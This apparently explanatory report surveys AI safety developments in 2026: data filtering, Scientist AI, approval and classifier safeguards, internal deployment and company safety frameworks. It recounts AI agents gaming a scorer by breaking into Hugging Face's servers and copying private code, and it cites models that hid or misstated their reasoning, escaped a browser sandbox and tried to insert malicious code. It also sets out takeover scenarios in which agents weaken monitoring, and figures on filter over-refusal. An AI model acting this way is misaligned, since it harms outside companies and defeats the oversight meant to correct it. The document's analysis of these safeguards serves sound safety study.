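The break-in was serious but far from a catastrophe. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face said in July that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models.

OpenAI's safeguards deserve little credit for that. Wijk and colleagues say activity fell from 12 July mainly because many agents reached the end of their runs and the attack revealed nothing useful about the scorer. The damage was small largely because the agents were pursuing a trivial goal. The incident is evidence that one term in the earlier risk formula, the chance that nobody stops a harmful action in time, was higher than OpenAI had assumed.

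In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thinks they could then bring in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research. Future agents might also be better at hiding what they do, so she isn't sure that people will get another warning as clear as this one.

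Her percentage is an impression, and nobody knows how to measure the distance. The incident provides the least evidence for the step she fears most, from fooling a scorer to a sustained effort to deceive people and keep power. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could shut down the agents, which had made no serious plans to prevent that. The investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

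Still, several conditions for a much worse accident were present. The agents broke into a well-run company, most of those that heard about the attack joined it, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were responsible. If the agents had been trying to destroy Hugging Face's data, they would have had that same week to do it.

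## Building or releasing less: technical choices and their costs

After the July incident, OpenAI mostly tried to improve the safeguards on its agents. A developer can also leave an ability out of a model, connect the model to fewer things or release it to fewer people. Each of these options gives up something customers would pay for, and some achieve little unless other developers do the same.

### Narrow models

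A developer can keep a model from learning to hack by training it on something other than text and code. For example, a *protein language model* learns from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences. This training lets it predict how a mutation will affect a protein without teaching it to hack computers.

Narrow models can still be dangerous. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) warns that people could misuse protein language models to help design new pathogens. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, which are small enough for others to modify cheaply.

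Narrow models may also perform worse than general ones in their own field. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted how a genetic change affects the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. General models in the same class as Mythos Preview beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. This is a single test, published by the company that sells the general models. But if the result holds more widely, drug companies that want the best predictions will buy general models that can also be used for hacking.

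### Removing dangerous text

A developer can also remove text that teaches a dangerous subject before training a general model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on such topics, then searched their training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents passed without further checks. The other 8% contained at least two of the terms, so a small AI classifier estimated whether each one was really about a dangerous topic. Since most documents needed only a word search, the filter used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

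O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. The strictest version of their filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search flagged. In one of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not seem to drop.

The researchers then tried to undo the filter's effect by *fine-tuning* the models, which means training them further on a smaller collection of text. This text was the kind the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, fail within several hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million fragments of text.

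That is a big improvement, but 305 million fragments is only about 1/1,800 of the amount used in the original training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing power for one such attack would cost about $50. The text would be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dangerous-biology dataset they used, along with its companion datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and that it contained fairly harmless stand-ins for truly dangerous material.

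A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. An agent with web access could find such passages by itself, though O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could have searched too, so the model adds little. Another technique, which scrambles how a model processes dangerous text, prevented models from using the passages they were given. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

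Filtering probably works best for facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it doesn't work for propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to help criminals, which don't depend on precise knowledge. It also looks unpromising for hacking. Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general skill with code, so a filter that prevented it would probably have to remove much of the coding skill that programmers pay for.

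### Later filters

A filter that removes whole documents discards harmless text and can still miss a dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual fragments instead. They mention that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents, which shows how little text a model may need to learn a skill.

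The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects because their largest model, with only 1.8 billion weights, was too weak to test for dangerous abilities. After filtering, that model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead was much less effective, leaving the model about as good as an ordinary one trained with 1/30 of the computing power. Filtering also became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger.

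Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend when they removed virus proteins from the training data of protein models. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones got 99% of the usual improvement in predicting mutations in other proteins, but only about 36% for viruses. Most of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, while predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly got worse. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored even the largest model's performance for about $80.

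A developer may want to give approved scientists knowledge that it withholds from everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model that stores what it learns about four sensitive subjects, including virology, in separate modules. A developer could supply the virology module to a vaccine laboratory and leave it out of the public version. The test model had only about 800 million weights, so nobody can yet tell how well this separation would work in a frontier model.

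### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build AI that has no goals of its own. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop *Scientist AI*, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal, suggested using Scientist AI to speed up research and to check the actions of other companies' agents.

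An ordinary model learns to continue text as its author would, and may pick up the author's aims along with the facts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose rewriting the data before training. If a website says that a pill cures baldness, the data would record that *the website claimed* this on a certain date. Only information such as direct measurements, mathematical proofs and program outputs would be recorded as fact.

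The system then has to explain why the website made the claim. One part of it, the Explainer, suggests possible reasons, and it always has to include the possibility that the claim is true. Another part, the Predictor, estimates how likely each reason is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such pill in a hundred works. Sellers make the claim for 90% of pills that work and 60% of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this pill works, given the claim, is

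(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) = 1.5%

A seller's claim that a pill works barely changes the chance that it does, because sellers make that claim whether or not it's true. A successful trial would change the chance much more. If working pills pass the trial 80% of the time and useless ones pass 5% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the pill works to about 20%. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every statement about the world, so training would adjust a neural network until its estimates came close to the right answers and agreed with one another.

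Training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Its developers couldn't even choose between two versions by comparing their results with customers. Reinforcement learning does reward models for the results of their outputs, and Bengio and colleagues think this is one way models acquire goals nobody gave them.

Their main theorem says that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most

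C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all possible ones that do equally well in training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one in a billion is dangerous and training makes them at most a thousand times as common, the chance of training producing a dangerous one is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many related answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

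Nobody has measured either number. Thorstad's objection to counting the states an agent could reach also applies here, though this time it weakens a reassuring argument. Training doesn't pick Predictors at random, so their rarity is reassuring only if C is small. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that a system trained to give true answers may still behave dishonestly in situations unlike its training. Bengio and colleagues concede that their design only partly solves this problem. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse either.

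Scientist AI was still in development in late 2026. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the step that rewrites the training data, but no finished method. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and test core components. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reports that in September Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million. That is a lot for a non-profit that started in 2025 with $40 million, but it is less than 0.05% of what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing power.

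### Turning the predictor into an agent

Gwern's argument suggests an obvious objection, that users would turn Scientist AI into an agent. A shop could write a short program that drafts a thousand emails, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to make a customer pay, sends the best one and starts again. This program would pursue a goal even though the Predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent this.

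Their answer is to add a check to the program. Before each action, the program would use the Predictor to estimate how much the action would raise the chance of specified harms, and it would do nothing if the estimate was too high. This could work well for a shop that wants to stay out of trouble. The goal would be in code that people can read, and an honest Predictor would report that the most profitable email was fraudulent. But a criminal with a copy of the system could delete the check. Scientist AI would therefore do more to prevent harm from goals that a model picks up in training than from goals that people give it.

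The Predictor might also make a worse agent than its competitors because it can't be trained with reinforcement learning on results. That matters less if another company's agent does the work and the Predictor only judges whether each action is safe. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero was developing the Predictor as such a guardrail in November 2026. A company could add the guardrail and keep its own agents, but it would have to pay for a prediction before each action and wait for the result.

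### Levels of autonomy

When a company connects a model to its systems, it has to decide how much the model may do alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat this as a design decision separate from the model's capability. They define five levels by the user's role. At the online shop, the levels might look like this:

| The engineer's role | What the assistant does |
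|---|---|
| Operator | Carries out one request at a time |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the engineer |
| Consultant | Leads the repair, and asks the engineer for advice and preferences |
| Approver | Works alone, but asks before risky steps |
| Observer | Runs the servers while the engineer watches and can stop it |

Feng and colleagues suggest certificates stating the level at which an agent may operate, which would give customers information that a capability score doesn't. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, similarly recommends that evaluators measure how much involvement an agent requires from its user.

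In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as they give AI agents more control, and that systems which keep some human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks than fully autonomous ones.

Keeping a person in control is a sensible default for a general agent with a company's passwords, but not for every system, as advanced chess and Waymo's taxis show. Nominal control achieves little if the person approves whatever appears on the screen.

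### Permissions and approval

The company can limit an agent's access to what its job requires, whatever the agent's level of autonomy. The shop's assistant could have an account that can restart servers and read error logs but can't open the customer database. The shop could limit how much computing power the assistant can rent in a day. It could also keep deleted backups recoverable for a week, which would have let the manager who asked for a smaller storage bill restore them.

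Someone has to work out what each job needs, and the agent will sometimes stop at two in the morning because it lacks a permission that nobody thought of. The tempting fix is to give it every permission. Harmless permissions can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records, though neither permission looks alarming by itself. (Developers also isolate agents from outside systems and monitor them, in case the other limits fail.)

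Human approval works well in small amounts. Suppose one reviewer works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, and one request in 10,000 is harmful:

| Requests a day | Time for each request | Harmful requests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 minutes | 0.5 |
| 200 | 2.4 minutes | 5 |
| 2,000 | 14 seconds | 50 |
| 20,000 | 1.4 seconds | 500 |

A reviewer who handles 2,000 requests a day has 14 seconds for each and receives a harmful one about once a week, or once in every 10,000 requests. Someone who approves everything without reading will be right 99.99% of the time, so with experience, reading will seem pointless. Adding reviewers gives each of them more time per request, but each then receives harmful requests even less often.

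The company can do better by asking for approval only when it matters. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible. If the reviewer saw only those, 2,000 actions a day would produce 16 requests, leaving half an hour for each. But software would have to identify those 16 correctly. The reviewer would also miss dangerous actions that are easy to reverse, such as loosening a safety limit on a power grid. These actions cause damage because nobody thinks to reverse them in time.

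### Selected users first

A developer deciding who can use a model can at least test it first. Project Glasswing gave Anthropic's partners time to repair flaws before attackers had a tool as good as Mythos Preview. In June 2026 Anthropic offered those partners an upgrade, Mythos 5.

OpenAI took a similar approach with its model Astra. It said Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The government can also push for a gradual release, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*.

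A developer that gives access only to selected defenders loses sales and leaves out many people who need the help. For example, a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have no security team and no contacts at Anthropic. The developer also has to decide who counts as a defender. Every additional partner is another place from which someone could steal or misuse access, so a programme that grows to include most defenders will lose some of its protection.

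### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on the same day as Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Smaller AI systems, called *classifiers*, check Fable 5's conversations for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

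An answer from Opus 4.8 is much more useful than a refusal, so Anthropic could make the safeguards strict. Outsiders who were offered a reward spent over 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that would let a user work as though the safeguards weren't there, and found none. But AISI made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent them completely.

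Three days after the launch, the US government restricted both models, and Anthropic suspended them. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and Anthropic says the technique got past them only for requests within that margin. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Access returned on 1 July.

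The biology safeguards were so broad that they caught questions about symptoms and laboratory results. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85%. A more accurate classifier or a looser one could produce this reduction, so the figure alone doesn't show whether the protection got weaker.

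Anthropic had also secretly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research. It dropped the secrecy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Users who don't know that a safeguard has affected a response may draw the wrong conclusion from a poor result, when they could have rephrased the question or used another model.

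### What a filter costs

Suppose people send a model ten million requests, and one in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 legitimate ones. This table compares three settings of an invented filter:

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests refused | Share of refusals that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 90%, refuses 0.1% of legitimate requests) | 900 | 100 | 9,999 | 8.3% |
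| Medium (catches 99%, refuses 1%) | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 1.0% |
| Strict (catches 99.9%, refuses 5%) | 999 | 1 | 499,950 | 0.2% |

Even the medium filter, which correctly classifies 99% of harmful requests and 99% of legitimate ones, refuses about a hundred legitimate requests for every harmful one it catches, because legitimate requests are so much more common.

Each step to a stricter setting also causes more extra refusals for every harmful request it stops. Moving from loose to medium stops 90 more harmful requests, with about 1,000 extra refusals for each. Moving from medium to strict stops only nine more, with about 44,000 extra refusals for each. That might be worthwhile if the nine requests could help start an epidemic, but not if they would produce slightly better spam. A developer can justify a stricter setting if it sends blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them,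 because each mistake then inconveniences users less.

Attackers also try more than once. If the medium filter has a 1% chance of missing each attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Banning users after a single flag would drive away most regular customers, because a legitimate user who sends 100 requests also has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again. Anthropic therefore keeps records of conversations with these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, which gives its business customers less privacy.

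### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer can avoid false alarms and jailbreaks by outsiders by not releasing the model. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it didn't intend to release.

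By November, people were openly arguing about this. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers had found these models hard or even impossible to control in tests, and some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps letting outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models.

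OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It pointed out that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic is right that internal deployment keeps the model away from most people who would misuse it and lets the company withdraw it at any time. It does much less to prevent harm that nobody told the model to cause. For example, OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own hacking tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project.

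An internal model may also have more dangerous access than a public one, because its developer may have it work on the code that trains or monitors the next model rather than on a customer's files. If it introduces a flaw there without anyone noticing, the flaw could affect every later model, including those the public uses.

Outsiders also have less chance to notice a problem. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use, their answers included both. Some employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will choose profit over safety. If a model never leaves the company, those executives decide almost alone how people use it.

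A company that keeps a model for internal use gives up the income from selling it, but its researchers can still use it to build the next one. An internal-only policy could therefore hide a race without slowing it. It could also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else has, not even the people who have to defend against those abilities.

### When a rival leaves the safeguards out

Limits on an agent's permissions still work when other companies don't use them. If the shop's assistant can't delete backups, a careless rival's assistant doesn't change that. The same is true of requiring approval for irreversible steps, and of a guardrail like Scientist AI, if it works, because these measures mainly prevent harm by the company's own system. A rival can still take customers by offering an agent that interrupts them less.

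Data filters, classifiers and restricted releases are more fragile, because they mainly keep an ability away from people who would misuse it, and those people can use someone else's model. In the Amazon case, blocking Fable 5 from demonstrating the exploit did not protect anyone from an attacker willing to use one of the other models that could demonstrate it.

Open-weight models are the hardest to safeguard, because anyone who runs one on their own computer can remove its classifier. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open models, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones. Researchers and start-ups reply that broad access is essential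 for competition and science. Both sides have a point, and the risk can be real even if the companies benefit from warning about it.

If a careful developer withholds a dangerous ability from the public and an open model matches it eight months later, the benefit of the delay depends on how people use those months. Delaying the release of instructions for making a pathogen doesn't make the pathogen less dangerous unless somebody prepares a vaccine in the meantime. In software, if a Glasswing partner uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw and its customers install the fix, they remain protected from that flaw after everyone else has a model that could have exploited it.

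## Company safety thresholds and plans to slow down

Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview only after seeing what the model could do. A company can also say in advance what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, before it has a valuable product and a close competitor. Anthropic published the first of these documents, called *frontier safety frameworks*, in September 2023, and other developers followed.

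A safety framework could require a developer to stop training a model, or only to add safeguards before selling it. The July attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI never planned to sell, so rules that apply only at release would not have covered that model.

### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it could plausibly lead to such harm and testers can measure it. The harm must also be immediate or irreparable, and something people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021. OpenAI tracks abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves AI.

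It then sets thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level for hacking if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working exploits for them without human help.

To measure a model's capabilities, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses requests and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's executives accept or reject.

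The threshold a model reaches determines which safeguards OpenAI needs and when. If a model reaches High for hacking, OpenAI needs safeguards against theft during development, against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### What happened when Astra reached Critical

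On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its new model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests, Astra had broken out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and had turned an ordinary user account on a well-defended operating system into one with full control. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its initial determination.

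The threshold didn't stop OpenAI from building or releasing Astra, but it may have slowed the work. OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both Astra's abilities and the attack on Hugging Face. The pause came after the attack, so we can't tell whether the threshold alone would have led to a pause.

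The rule was also easier to satisfy than the word "halt" suggests. In 2025, OpenAI had not specified any safeguards for the Critical level and said it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. In August 2026, it was still planning an update. In the weeks after the attack, it wrote stricter requirements, applied them, and judged for itself that they were sufficient.

Those requirements did place a burden on OpenAI, which estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. The model's behaviour also seems to have improved. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks along with a tempting way to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, though a model that recognised the trap would get the same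 score.

A threshold based on tests takes effect late, because testers can confirm a dangerous ability only after a developer has trained the model. OpenAI's framework also covers models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical threshold, but a developer that can't forecast abilities well will often get its first clear warning by testing the finished model.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) have the same basic structure as OpenAI's framework, but differ on most of the points that could stop a model:

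| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI that improves AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research, evading oversight |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Executives, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" |
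| Does crossing a threshold stop training? | Only in certain competitive situations | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Not for lack of release safeguards, though the model's weights need adequate security |
| What a rival's conduct can change | Whether Anthropic has promised to delay | How strong OpenAI's safeguards must be | How much risk Google DeepMind thinks a release adds |

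Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for hacking, even though hacking was a main reason it restricted Mythos Preview. A company can evidently hold back a model without having a threshold for the ability that worries it. A company can also release a model that has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra, which had crossed the company's threshold for hacking.

Google DeepMind's framework is the clearest example of rules about release. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before offering the model to outsiders. It can keep training the model and using it internally without meeting that condition. For models that could automate AI research or evade basic oversight, the condition also applies to risky internal use, but not to further training.

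Outsiders have criticised how much the companies leave to their own judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis, welcomes the lower thresholds that Google DeepMind added in April but calls the section on governance "thin". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from 2025, objects that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it has to be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted eight companies with conditions for halting development, including all three of these companies, but the count doesn't separate those that must stop from those that have only described when they might.

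### When a rival is careless

OpenAI's policy allows it to weaken its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. If every company followed this rule, standards couldn't keep falling, because the company with the weakest safeguards would have no less protective rival to justify weakening them further. But one company that ignored the rule could lower the standard for all the others.

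Google DeepMind doesn't require itself to stay ahead of a rival. When it estimates the risk of a release, it can take into account that a similar model with weak safeguards is already available, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of one more release, but it becomes a problem if several companies use each other's releases to justify their own.

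Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first poorly protected model creates a 5% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and a second raises this to 5.5%. The second company can truthfully say that it added only half a percentage point. If the first company expected the second to release its model anyway, it can say the same. The two companies would then accept responsibility for a total of one percentage point of risk, although together they created a risk of 5.5%.

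### Anthropic withdraws its promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop if necessary, whatever its rivals did, and had committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model that had crossed a threshold only after the stronger safeguards were in place.

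The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 was a complete rewrite. It lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do, and separately lists the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic says it dropped the promise because the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The leader in the race model is in a similar position, because a less careful follower can overtake it. But Anthropic also admits that it had not yet faced such a situation; it dropped the promise because it thought it might have to keep it in the future.

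A critic commenting on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that, over years of conversations, Anthropic employees had said the company would revise the policy as it learned more, but had never said the policy depended on other companies adopting similar ones. The critic called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

In another version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies explains that one aim was to create urgency. If a company isn't allowed to train a model with a certain ability until it has a certain safeguard, everyone who wants the model has a reason to help build the safeguard. A company that can carry on without the safeguard has less of that pressure.

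The research organisation GovAI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, though it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are fair. Anthropic's new policy describes more accurately what the company would do, but that is less reassuring than what it had promised.

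### What is left of the promise

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which require a "highly capable" model:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
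| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A rival is close behind and can't make a strong argument for safety | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

The last situation is the dangerous one in the race model, and it also most resembles 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were close rivals and neither had shown that it could control a much more capable system. Anthropic's firm promises therefore cover the cases in which stopping would disadvantage it least.

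A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the rate of progress. Anthropic illustrates the second condition with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double that rate, developers would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

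In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady rate of progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would slow without AI. It argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. The clarification is defensible, but it means Anthropic writes the threshold, revises it as models approach it, and decides when a model has crossed it.

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to show an unredacted copy to at least 200 employees. The reports can cover models that the company uses only internally. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rival models are dangerous too, its board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. More people will therefore know about a risky decision and can object to it, but the company can still make it.

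### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry should slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. That sounds a lot like the second condition for a highly capable model, although "drastically faster" isn't a measurement.

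His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that agents with similar motives and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of such agents might take over the whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a judgement about future models, but it is based on real behaviour. He didn't treat the attack as one company's failure, since Anthropic and others had had similar incidents.

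In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause. Models couldn't yet act coherently or deceive people very well, and he compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models showed plenty of bad behaviour to study. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers use the time well.

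He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of ongoing access as employees, so they could check its training methods and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government help to do this because some such agreements raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones that each side could verify.

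The use of outside evaluators is the only part of Amodei's plan that binds Anthropic now. The company committed to this whatever its rivals do, and called on governments to make other companies do the same. An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have noticed that the company wasn't monitoring its hacking tests. But under Amodei's plan, evaluators would check and report, and they couldn't stop a training run. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator with legal powers. Mills also reports doubts about some evaluators' independence, because they have close ties to the industry and share investors and funders with it.

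Other leaders quickly agreed, at least in general. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was considering slowing down. The second step would need President Trump's help, but he said he would not slow AI development.

### OpenAI's rules for training

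Later in September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, arguments backed by evidence that the run is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, another OpenAI employee must write a report looking for flaws in the argument, and the team that wants to train the model must respond to it. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then read the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't respond to an urgent alert in time, training stops automatically. If someone finds a new problem that may undermine the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all the runs it affects.

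These rules could change a decision to build. If OpenAI had paused training when its staff first noticed the agents' messages in May, the research model might not have learned the habits it showed in July. But the leaders would first have had to understand why the messages mattered. Every reviewer with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the rules into practice in late September.

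### The White House accord

On 29 September, companies made voluntary commitments with President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, so the accord is not only about AI that surpasses people.

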